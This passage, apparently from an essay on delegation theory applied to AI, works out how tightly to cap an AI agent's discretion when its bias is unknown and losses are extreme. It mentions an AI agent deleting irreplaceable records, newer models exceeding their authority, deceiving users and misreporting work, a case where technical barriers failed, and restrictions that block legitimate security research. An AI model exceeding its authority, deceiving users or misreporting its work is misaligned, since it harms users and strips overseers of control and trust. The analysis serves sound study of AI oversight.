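Legislatures face a milder version of the problem, because an agency that breaks the law risks a penalty. In Gailmard's model of subversion, penalties that grow with the size of the breach let the legislature accept some disobedience. Chen and colleagues assume that a principal cannot punish an AI. Cutting off internet access, unlike an instruction, doesn't depend on the AI's compliance, so it is closer to the cap in the formula. But technical barriers can also fail, as the GitHub case showed.

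### Extreme losses

Some failures may be far worse than the cap formula's squared losses imply. If an AI agent deletes the only copy of a company's records, nobody can undo the mistake.

For an agent with a known bias, the best limit was the same however steeply losses rose. This is no longer true when the bias is unknown. If the loss is the distance raised to a power k, the best cap is

c = R − (E[aᵏ])^(1/k)

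The table applies this to the AI from the testing example before it takes any test, again with R = 1.

| Power k | Missing by twice as much is worse by a factor of | Best cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.29 |

As losses get steeper, the cap approaches 0.1, which is the right cap for an AI certain to have the larger bias. The cap then depends less on the average result of an alignment test and more on the worst plausible result, but rare bad cases are the hardest to rule out by testing.

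OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a capability with this kind of risk. The company judged that GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find unknown software vulnerabilities and devise attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards. Greater capability allowed the model to do more for a user, but it also increased the damage that a mistake or misuse could cause.

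### Goals that are not one distance

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing its work but worse at staying within its task. A single distance cannot describe both changes. Suppose an older model leaves work unfinished by 0.4 and exceeds its authority by 0.1, while a newer one leaves work unfinished by 0.1 and exceeds its authority by 0.4. Both are the same distance from what the user wants, but if her loss is the sum of the squared deviations, with overstepping weighted four times as heavily, it is 0.20 with the older model and 0.65 with the newer one.

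The GPT-6 Astra system card has separate evaluations of whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users and behaves badly in realistic work. Separate results are more useful than one overall score because a user can weight them by her priorities and the task. A tendency to exceed authority matters little if the AI has no tools, and inaccurate reports matter less if she can check the work directly.

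It may also be unclear whose goals the distance should be measured from. Korinek and Balwit call a system *directly aligned* if it pursues its operator's goals, and *socially aligned* if it takes account of everyone it affects. They describe a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network, as its operator wants, but makes politics more polarised. Its bias is zero when measured from the operator's goals and large when measured from the public's. The operator would give it full discretion, in line with the ally principle.

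OpenAI's cybersecurity restrictions address a conflict of this kind, since a model that did exactly what a criminal asked would be perfectly aligned with its user. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at exploiting software flaws, and that OpenAI tightened its default restrictions on riskier requests. The company acknowledges that this blocks some legitimate security research and makes the new model less useful for permitted work. It has accepted those losses because it can't reliably tell which users would do harm, much as a legislature sets a tighter cap for every agency when a few might be badly biased.
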